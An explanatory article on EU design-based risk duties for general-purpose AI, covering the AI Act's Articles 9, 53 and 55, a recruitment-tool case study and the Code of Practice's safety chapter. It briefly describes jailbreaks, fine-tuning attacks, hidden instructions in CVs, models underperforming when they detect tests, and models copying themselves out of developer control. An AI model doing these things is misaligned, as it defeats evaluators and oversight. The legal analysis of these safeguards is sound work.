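# Design-Based Risk Mitigation Duties for General-Purpose AI Models

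## What does it mean to reduce risk by design?

A design-based duty to reduce risk is a legal obligation to make a product safer by changing the product itself. In artificial intelligence, these duties fall on companies that train models and companies that build products around them. They exist alongside more familiar duties, such as warning users, keeping records and reporting accidents. The main example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. The EU amended the Act in July 2026.

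Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent at home. The company behind the chatbot can prepare for that request in several ways. It can build the model so that it won't give usable instructions, either by removing the relevant chemistry from the training data or by training the model to refuse such requests. It can leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that checks each question and draft answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Or it can prohibit customers from asking for weapons in its terms of use.

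These measures fail in different ways. Terms of use only work on people who intend to obey them. A filter also works on people who don't, but only if it detects the request, and a user may get past it by wording the question oddly or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Similar tricks, known as jailbreaks, can defeat a trained refusal because the knowledge is still in the model. A model that never learned the chemistry can reveal much less, but it is also less useful to a toxicologist.

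"Mitigation by design" covers whatever the company builds into the model or the product, including trained refusals and filters, but not the terms of use.

### The order of measures

Product safety engineers had ranked these kinds of measure before anyone sold a general-purpose chatbot. The usual source is Guide 51, a document that two international standards bodies publish for people who draft safety standards. Its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), sets this order of priority for reducing risk:

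1. inherently safe design, which means eliminating hazards or reducing risks by changing the design or operating characteristics of the product;
2. guards and protective devices;
3. information for end users.

Guide 51 is guidance for drafters of standards, not a law for manufacturers, but legislators have put the same order of priority into statutes, most plainly in EU machinery law. The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that already had an order of priority. Manufacturers must follow three principles "in the order given": eliminate hazards or, if that is impossible, minimise risks through design; take protective measures against the risks that remain; and inform users of any risks left after those measures.

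A bench saw, for example, can throw a piece of wood back at the person using it. Under the Regulation, the manufacturer must build the saw so that it does not eject wood or, where that is impossible, so that the ejected piece endangers nobody. The blade also keeps spinning after the motor stops, so the saw needs an automatic brake if someone could touch the blade in that time. The instructions then list the residual risks, which are those that remain after these measures, and any protective equipment the operator should wear. A label warning people to keep their hands clear does not make up for a missing brake. The European Commission applies the same order to exhaust fumes in its guide to the 2006 directive. The manufacturer first reduces the fumes as far as possible, and only then protects the air that the operator breathes.

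ISO/IEC use this order because protection inherent in the product is likely to keep working, whereas experience shows that even good guards "can fail or be violated" and that users may not follow instructions. Each step down the list also moves work from the designer, who can fix a hazard once for every copy of the product, to the user, who has to avoid it every time.

The setting also matters, because an employer can train workers and make them wear goggles, but nobody does that in a private home. Some consumers cannot understand the hazard at all. Guide 51 therefore states that information must not substitute for safe design or guards. It also states that designers should take predictable human behaviour into account, so they cannot simply blame customers for using the product wrongly. The AI Act adopts this concept, known as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and widens it to include misuse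 that may result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

A manufacturer does not have to remove every hazard, because a product may need one to work, as a saw needs a sharp blade. Guide 51 aims for tolerable risk, the level people accept in a given context based on society's current values, and calls for guards where safe design cannot reasonably do enough. The same limit applies to a general-purpose model, because its knowledge of chemistry is both a hazard and part of the reason people pay for it.

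The comparison with machinery is limited in two ways. A saw operator wants to avoid injury and so has a reason to heed warnings, but a person who asks a model how to make a nerve agent wants to cause harm. The likely victims have also never seen the terms of use. Information is therefore less effective against AI misuse than it is for machines, and guards have to withstand deliberate attack as well as carelessness.

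The other problem is how to classify a trained refusal. It changes how the model operates, so it fits Guide 51's definition of inherently safe design. But a jailbreak can bypass it, much as a worker can unscrew a guard. The argument for ranking design first is that built-in protection lasts. This is more true when a model lacks knowledge than when it has learned to withhold it. Being built into the model therefore does not by itself make a refusal better than a filter.

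### Design duties and other duties

A good way to recognise a design duty is to ask whether an inspector would check compliance by examining the product. For a duty to document, the inspector reads a file, and an accurate file satisfies the duty even if the model it describes is dangerous. For a duty to report, the inspector checks whether the company told the authorities about an incident in time. Duties of conduct concern what the company and its staff do. Under the AI Act's amended article on AI literacy, for example, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

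Real provisions often mix these. Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a highly capable model to "assess and mitigate" certain risks. Assessing is conduct, while mitigating may well require a change to the model. But the article doesn't specify any feature, so the provider could also try to comply through other measures, such as stricter checks on who gets access. Article 50 also mixes them, by requiring providers to design certain systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This is a duty to provide information, which Guide 51 ranks last, but the provider has to do so through the product itself, not just in a manual.

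Two older EU laws contain similar duties. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, requires "data protection by design". An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must build privacy principles into the processing, such as using no more data than it needs, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. Its default settings must limit the data to what each purpose requires. What the organisation must do depends on cost, risk and the state of the art. The GDPR duty falls on the organisation that uses the data, even if it bought the software from someone else, whereas the AI Act puts its design duties mainly on the company that made the product.

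Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must identify the systemic risks of their services and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The article lists adapting the service's design or features as the first possible measure and adapting its terms and conditions as the second, but it doesn't rank one above the other. Platforms therefore have a duty to mitigate risks, but no general duty to change a service's design before changing its terms and conditions.

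This is closer to the AI Act's rules for the most capable models than machinery law is. Palumbo's *Systemic risk management as an emerging regulatory approach in EU digital legislation* (2026) treats the two laws as examples of one distinctive approach. It notes that how to implement the approach is uncertain, and that blending public and private governance in new ways may cause problems. The company finds the risk and proposes the remedy, and the regulator then decides whether that was enough. A saw manufacturer also assesses its own risks, but the Machinery Regulation requires it to fit a brake.

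### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The AI Act attaches different duties to models and to systems. A large language model, for example, is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Before anyone can chat with it, someone must add an interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a web search tool. The finished product is an AI system.

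The developer launches a chatbot of its own. It also rents the model to a recruitment software firm, which builds a tool that ranks job applications and sells it under the firm's own brand. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to hire cashiers. The definitions in the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, give each company its role:

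- The developer is the **provider** of the model, because it developed the model and places it on the market under its own name. Charging money makes no difference.
- The developer is also the provider of the chatbot, which is a system. Since the chatbot integrates a model, the developer is a **downstream provider** too, even though the model is its own.
- The recruitment firm is a downstream provider that integrates another company's model. Recruitment is one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, so its tool is likely to be a high-risk system.
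- The supermarket chain is a **deployer**, an organisation that uses a system in its professional activity.

Only some safeguards pass down this chain. If the developer has trained the model to refuse requests for nerve agents, that training carries over to the recruitment tool. A filter on the developer's chatbot does not cover the recruitment tool unless the developer also runs it on the traffic of business customers. The chatbot's terms of use bind only the people who use the chatbot. The recruitment firm therefore needs to know which safeguards it has received, which is why a documentation duty can matter for safety. Under Article 53 of the Act, the model's provider must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal obligations.

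### General-purpose models and the compute presumption

Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems, regardless of how the provider places it on the market. A model still in research, development or prototyping falls outside the definition until its provider places it on the market. The definition clearly covers a model that writes code, translates and summarises contracts, and clearly excludes one that only reads chest X-rays. It sets no numerical threshold for "significant generality", so the cases in between are a matter of judgement.

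The Act singles out general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

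Engineers often estimate training compute as about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of text) in the training data.

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it.

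A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise during training. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

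The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it used less compute than the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider that disagrees must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

Compute is an attractive test because a provider can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. But it measures only what went into the model, and better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations, so the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when such progress makes it necessary. The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises with the most advanced models, while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission changes it. As the frontier advances, more models will probably exceed the threshold while falling well short of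 that standard, and their providers will have stronger grounds for a rebuttal.

### Who owes what, and from when

The European Commission presents the AI Act's rules for AI systems as a pyramid with four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. A system's level depends largely on its use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it has no obvious place in the pyramid. The Act covers these models in a separate chapter with its own two tiers.

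The amendment of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left those two tiers largely unchanged but postponed the dates for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay was meant to give businesses more time to understand and implement technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, shortly before the original deadline of 2 August 2026 for most of these rules. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by a Slovenian regulator, lists the same new dates as the amended text.

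| Who | Provision | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of any general-purpose model | Article 53 | Keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content. No general duty to mitigate risk. | 2 August 2025; for models on the market before that date, 2 August 2027 |
| Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Article 55, in addition to Article 53 | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against attack | Same dates as Article 53 |
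| Providers of high-risk systems | Article 9 | Run a risk management system that puts design first | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Providers of systems that can generate sexual imagery | Article 5, new points (ba) and (bb) | Do not market systems meant for non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
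| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Article 50(1) | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Article 50(2) | Mark the output in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026; for systems on the market before that date, 2 December 2026 |

Articles 53 and 55, which set duties for providers of general-purpose models, have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine these providers until 2 August 2026.

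The AI Act's duties for a chatbot asked for a nerve agent recipe depend on the model it runs on. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate that risk, though it does not prescribe a refusal or a filter. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, Article 53 requires the provider to describe the model but does not specify what it should refuse. A chatbot not marketed for a particular sensitive use is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 9 probably does not apply either. Article 50 still requires the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and mark its output as AI-generated, but the Act leaves refusal voluntary for the provider of such a chatbot. Any legal duty to refuse would have to come from national law or from the EU rules on product safety and consumer protection that apply alongside the Act.

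## Does the rule for high-risk systems reach general-purpose models?

Article 9 is the AI Act's clearest requirement to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings. It covers only high-risk systems, and a model on its own is not a system. It therefore applies to a general-purpose model only when the model is part of a high-risk system, and it binds the company that provides that system. A tool sold for ranking job applicants is clearly high-risk. A chatbot that can rank applicants and do thousands of other tasks is much harder to classify, because its classification depends on what its provider intended it for.

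### The steps of Article 9

The amended text, as Osborne Clarke sets it out, requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must keep returning to four tasks:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
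3. evaluate other risks that come to light in data gathered after launch;
4. adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified in the first task.

The second task covers misuse, but the duty to adopt measures refers back only to the first, which concerns proper use. A provider could therefore argue that it must study misuse but need not act on it. Article 9(5) supports the opposite reading, because its design duty covers risks "identified and evaluated" under all four tasks. That reading is more sensible, since evaluating a risk would have little point if nobody had to reduce it.

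Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. If a hiring tool lets an employer cut its recruitment staff, no design choice would prevent that, so those job losses fall outside Article 9. But most faults in the provider's own product stay in scope, because the provider can give useful information about them. It can't leave a defect out of the analysis just because it doesn't know how to fix it.

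Article 9(5) sets the standard for the measures themselves. The residual risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk of the system. In choosing its measures, the provider must ensure:

- (a) elimination or reduction of the risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development";
- (b) where appropriate, adequate mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate;
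- (c) the information that the Act requires for deployers and, where appropriate, training for them.

Article 9(5) follows the order used for machinery, but its first step is less strict. It accepts either elimination or reduction of a risk, instead of allowing reduction only where elimination is impossible. A provider that reduces a risk as far as is feasible has therefore complied with point (a), even if some of the risk remains. The provider must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The article sets no numerical threshold for acceptability and doesn't specify who decides. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may later disagree.

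The provider must also consider how much knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have, and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. It must test the system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance, so that it cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

### What is "technically feasible"?

The Act does not define "technically feasible", and courts have not interpreted the phrase because Article 9 does not apply yet. The first uncertainty is whether cost counts. A recruitment firm that dislikes the biases of a rented model could, in principle, train its own on carefully chosen data. Engineers know how to do this, so it is technically feasible, but the expense would bankrupt most recruitment firms.

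Article 9(5) favours the strict view that cost is irrelevant, because it doesn't mention cost. The GDPR's article on data protection by design does, so EU legislators evidently know how to include it. Other parts of the Act favour a more lenient view. Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" address. Article 8 requires compliance in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which suggests methods that competent firms already use. Article 9(4) calls for "an appropriate balance" in how providers implement their measures.

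A supporter of the strict view could reply to the first point that Article 9(3) determines which risks count, not how much a provider must do about them. Once a cheap measure exists, the risk is in scope, and the provider must reduce it as far as technology allows. A court is unlikely to accept this argument because, taken literally, it could oblige a firm to pay for an extremely expensive complete fix once someone discovers a cheap partial one. Cost will probably excuse a firm from training its own model, but a firm that leaves out a well-known and affordable safeguard to protect its profit margin would have a weak case.

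Lost usefulness raises a similar difficulty. The Act can hardly require a ranking tool to stop ranking applicants, even though that would prevent it from discriminating, because high-risk systems must comply in light of their intended purpose and the tool would no longer serve one. Most safeguards reduce usefulness much less than that. Suppose the firm stops the tool from reading cover letters because the model favours applicants who write like native speakers. The rankings may become slightly worse at predicting who will do the job well, but the change is still technically feasible. The firm's better argument is that Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and that Article 9(4) lets it balance the two requirements. It would need evidence of how much accuracy it loses and how much bias it removes, and a general complaint that customers prefer the old version would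 not be enough.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

The firm that rents a model and sells a tool for ranking job applicants can hardly dispute that its tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give almost exactly this product as an example. Under the draft, the tool is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule its ranking, because human involvement does not change what a system is for.

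The Act exempts some systems in sensitive areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. But it never exempts one that profiles people, which includes evaluating their likely performance at work, as a ranking tool does. A tool that only schedules interviews would be exempt, as would one that writes job descriptions from qualifications chosen by a human recruiter. If the job-description tool chose the qualifications itself, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. All of these tools could run on the same model.

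Once the firm accepts that Article 9 applies, it lists the risks. Some arise in ordinary use, such as the model marking down women or disabled applicants. Others involve foreseeable misuse. A recruiter may look only at the top five names, even though the instructions require a review of every file, or may use the tool to choose whom to dismiss. An applicant may hide an instruction to the model in white text on a white page. The firm can take steps against each of these risks, but some of the causes are in a model it did not train.

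| Risk | What the firm can build into the tool | What remains in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks people down for their sex, age or origin | Remove names, photos and birth dates before the model sees the CV | Associations with subtler clues, such as a women's sports club or a career break |
| The model invents a qualification | Make it quote the CV for every score, and check automatically that the quotation exists | The tendency to misread or invent |
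| An applicant hides an instruction in the CV | Pass on only the text that a human reader would see | The tendency to obey instructions found in documents |
| The recruiter reads only the top five | Show broad bands instead of exact ranks, and require a reason for each rejection | Nothing, because the risk comes from the tool and its user |

Suppose the firm takes 1,000 real CVs and writes two versions of each, one suggesting a man and one suggesting a woman. It decides beforehand that the shortlisting rates for the two groups may differ by at most two percentage points. In the first test, the tool shortlists 31% of the men and 26% of the women, so it fails. The firm removes names and photos, and the gap falls to three points. It then has the model answer fixed questions about skills and experience instead of giving an overall score, and ordinary software calculates the score from the answers.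 This reduces the gap to 1.5 points, which is within the limit.

The tool has passed the firm's own test, but the firm still has to justify the two-point limit and decide whether the remaining gap is acceptable. Equality law applies separately and may be stricter. If the firm can't remove the gap through design, it can add controls, such as an alert when the shortlists for a vacancy become lopsided. Finally, the firm tells the supermarket chain that buys the tool what it measured and trains the chain's recruiters to look beyond the top of the list.

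The firm might argue that the last one and a half points come from the model and so fall outside Article 9(3). This argument is weak because choosing a model is part of designing the system. The firm could have tested three models and rented the least biased. It can also adjust how the tool uses the model, or warn buyers about the remaining bias. It cannot inspect the training data or retrain the original model, so it depends on the developer for that. The developer must give the firm information under Article 53, but has no general duty to reduce the bias unless the model has systemic risk.

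This split can be reasonable. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that some risks are best tackled once, in the model. For example, if a model reproduces sensitive training data, they consider a single fix by the developer more reliable than overlapping filters in every product. They also point out that a developer cannot fully foresee what will happen once someone connects the model to particular tools and uses it in a particular setting. Bias in hiring has elements of both, since the developer can weaken the associations behind it, but only the recruitment firm knows what the job requires and which differences between applicants should count.

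### A chatbot that a recruiter uses to rank applicants

Now suppose the supermarket chain never buys the tool. One of its recruiters pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. The applicants face much the same risks as before, but nobody has removed their names or tested the rankings.

The argument that the chatbot is not high-risk starts from the Act's definitions. A system falls into the recruitment category if its provider intends it for recruitment, and the intended purpose is the use specified in the provider's instructions, promotional materials, statements and technical documentation. Use outside that purpose is misuse, even when foreseeable. Article 9 addresses foreseeable misuse of systems that are already high-risk, but such misuse doesn't make a system high-risk. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, makes a version of this argument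 in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. She says a provider could argue that it did not design its system specifically for a high-risk use, which is different from failing to prevent one. Savova adds that the argument would fail if the provider's documentation referred to such uses.

A capable chatbot can attempt tasks in most of the Act's eight sensitive areas, from marking exams to assessing asylum claims. If that ability were enough to make a system high-risk, nearly every chatbot would be high-risk in many ways at once. Its provider would have to test it against metrics suited to each of those purposes, including ones the provider had never considered. The Act also has a rule for cases where someone turns a general-purpose system that was not high-risk into one that is, which would make little sense if all such systems were high-risk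 from the start.

The opposing argument is that the provider knows how people use its product. Recruiters read documents and compare people, and a chatbot is good at both. If one sentence in the terms of use could take the product out of Article 9, every provider would add it and keep charging for the product. Recruiters might never read that sentence, and applicants wouldn't. The Act's supervision rules also give this argument some support. As CEE Legal Matters notes, they envisage authorities investigating general-purpose systems usable "for at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". But that rule concerns how authorities cooperate, so it is weak evidence that usability alone determines a system's classification.

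Gardhouse and colleagues say the law does not settle whether a provider's own account of a system's intended use is enough, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it. They warn that systems with a large effect on people's lives could escape the Act's main duties.

### The Commission's draft answer

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines addresses general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses and the system will be high-risk. This applies particularly if the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, presentation or product positioning promote it. Any limits must be clear, concrete and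 coherent across all the provider's materials.

Under this approach, a chatbot would be high-risk if it were advertised as an assistant "for any task" and its terms never mentioned recruitment. It would also be high-risk if its terms prohibited ranking applicants but its website offered a ready-made prompt for comparing CVs. A provider that consistently rules out recruitment uses and never promotes them should be able to keep its chatbot out of the category.

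The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may be difficult to rebut. Many providers explicitly advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, so they would have to change their marketing as well as their terms.

Gardhouse and colleagues give a slightly stricter account of the draft, in which a disclaimer fails if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under the Commission's wording, a disclaimer fails only if the provider's presentation provides for or promotes those uses. The difference matters to a chatbot provider because it can easily stop advertising that its product can compare CVs, but it can't remove that ability without making the product worse at comparing other documents.

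The draft is well supported when a provider's marketing contradicts its terms, because the Act's definition expressly includes promotional materials. Its treatment of providers that don't mention a use is more open to challenge. A provider that has never mentioned recruitment can argue that it has not specified recruitment as a use, and that the Commission is turning a foreseeable use into an intended one. The Commission could answer that "any task" includes recruitment. Either reading is possible, and the guidelines cannot settle the question because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also still a draft. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and adoption of the final version was scheduled for the end of the year.

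Some providers had begun to prohibit high-risk uses in their licences before the draft appeared. In the CEE Legal Matters article, Savova notes that the most advanced business customers already look at these policies when negotiating. Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing could imagine providers competing on which uses they allow. If a provider bans CV screening for the public but allows it for a few large clients, the draft's general principles do not address whether the whole chatbot is high-risk or only the version those clients use. Burdening every customer because of a few seems disproportionate, and the two versions arguably have different intended purposes.

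The test in paragraph 12 depends almost entirely on what the provider writes. A provider that consistently excludes recruitment as a use of its chatbot has no duties for that use under Article 9, the Act's strongest design duty, even if it leaves the product unchanged. The draft does not require the chatbot to refuse when someone pastes in forty CVs. Editing the website is cheaper than building in such a refusal, though the refusal would make the exclusion more credible.

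Under Article 25, the recruiter's employer may also take on the provider's duties by using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose, which would make it answerable for a system it cannot redesign. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls this a potential "massive time bomb" because one employee's shortcut could trigger those duties without management knowing.

### Why the duties start later

Article 9 does not apply yet. The amendment moved its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

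Recital 2 of the amending regulation, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, cites late national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems as a second reason, besides the unfinished standards. Together these delays made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

The Commission was also late in publishing its classification guidelines. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties were due to start, but even the draft did not appear until 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that this delay was a key reason the amendment moved so quickly. Businesses also pushed for the amendment, including more than 110 EU-based companies that lobbied for a two-year pause.

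Some existing products may remain exempt for longer. The Act generally covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission gives that date as 2 August 2026 in its draft guidelines, which it wrote before the amendment took effect. A recruitment tool built on a rented model may not stay exempt for long, because developers replace their models often and swapping the model could well count as a significant design change.

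## What must providers of the most capable models do?

Unlike Article 9, Article 55 already applies to new models. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, regardless of their intended use. Under Recital 114 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*), the duties apply whether the provider offers the model on its own or as part of a system or product. A company may keep its chatbot out of Article 9 by stating on its website that the chatbot is not for recruitment, but this does not exempt the underlying model from Article 55.

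### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55(1) requires the provider to:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would;
- (b) "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, release or use;
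- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The July 2026 amendment left these four points alone, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms.

Point (b) comes closest to a design duty, but it lists no measures, sets no order of priority and defines no acceptable level of risk. Article 9, by contrast, puts design before information and requires the residual risk to be acceptable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, commented in July 2025 that it was unclear what "assess and mitigate" meant in practice. Christoph Winter, who edits a new commentary on this part of the Act, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose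 AI Law* (2026) that many of that part's most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

The duty covers development, so a provider cannot wait until launch to think about risk. It also covers sources of risk, so the provider has to look at causes, such as refusals that an attacker can easily remove. The Act's definition of systemic risk, printed beside the article in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, excludes many ordinary harms. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread at scale through the products built on the models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

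Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Article 55(2) reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, although CSET describes signatories of the Code as having it too.

### How the Code finds and measures risks

The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for how to "assess and mitigate". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter in full, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

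A signatory first writes a Framework, a standing document that sets out how it will judge its models. It must approve the Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. The model itself then goes through a cycle:

1. identify the systemic risks;
2. analyse each one;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable;
4. if they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The company completes this cycle before release and repeats it whenever something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. In between, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after training has used a certain amount of compute.

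Every signatory must examine four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including making it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

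A signatory whose model could explain how to make a nerve agent therefore has to address that risk. It must also look for other risks, starting with examples that range from major accidents to discrimination and child sexual abuse material, but it only has to address those that meet the definition of systemic risk. A provider could argue that bias in ranking job applicants does not meet this definition, because smaller and older models show it too. If that argument succeeds, the recruitment firm cannot rely on Article 55 to make the provider fix the bias.

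*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise. There was considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to focus on extreme risks to society or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The final four risks include fundamental rights only to a very limited extent, under harmful manipulation.

To analyse a risk, the signatory gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a rating such as "moderate".

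Testing is difficult because a model may refuse a task it could perform, or do badly on purpose when it detects a test. Testers must therefore draw out its full abilities, using skills and tools at least equal to those of the people likely to misuse it. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified. A provider that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty.

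### Risk tiers and the safety margin

For each specified risk, the provider defines tiers of capability that correspond to levels of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do now. The Framework describes in general terms what safeguards the provider will need at each tier. A model that reaches a tier needs the safeguards for that tier, but it is not automatically too dangerous to release.

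*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with established risk management standards, which usually have explicit methods for determining how much risk is tolerable. Developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds instead. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but the same capability can pose different risks depending on where the model is used. A model that can help someone grow a pathogen is much more dangerous on a public website than on an isolated computer in a vaccine laboratory. The Code therefore also requires the provider to justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

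The decision must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or people get around its safeguards. The Code sets no figure for the margin, which only has to be appropriate for the risk.

If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before it goes any further with the model. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model and add safeguards, as necessary, then run the assessment again. The rule covers development as well as release, so it could require a company to halt training. Restrictions can include changes to the licence, and the Code does not rank restrictions below technical safeguards.

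### Safeguards that withstand attack

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases and distributes the model. The Code gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, and an attacker can use it to undo the model's refusals.

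The measure then lists eight examples of safeguards:

1. filtering and cleaning the training data;
2. monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
3. training the model to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully;
4. staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users or by not offering the model for download at first;
5. giving other companies tools to reduce the risks;
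6. techniques that provide high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour;
7. techniques that make it safer for AI agents to work alongside each other, such as identification for models;
8. other emerging methods, such as making the model's reasoning transparent or stopping it from subverting its other safeguards.

The eight mitigations listed in Measure 5.1 are optional examples. The Code's glossary supports this reading, because it defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, and Measure 5.1 uses that word for robustness but not for the list. A signatory could use none of the eight if other mitigations worked, or use several and still fail to comply because attackers can easily defeat them.

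The Code sets no order of priority among mitigations. Its robustness requirement partly makes up for this, because a company can hardly rely on terms of use alone to stop people trying to make weapons. But the Code still lets providers block access to dangerous knowledge with a strong enough filter instead of removing that knowledge from the model.

A filter can count as mitigation even though Article 55 is about models and a filter is usually part of a system. A recital in the Code extends assessment and mitigation to the software around the model, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it. But if the developer's filter covers only its own chatbot, the developer still has to show that the risk from the recruitment firm's tool is acceptable.

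The provider must also test its safeguards, and the more its case for release depends on a particular safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be.

### Theft and serious incidents

Someone who steals a model gets it without the filters around it. Commitment 6 of the Code therefore requires signatories to decide which attackers they must keep out. These include insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's control, and outside groups not working for a state. The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure.

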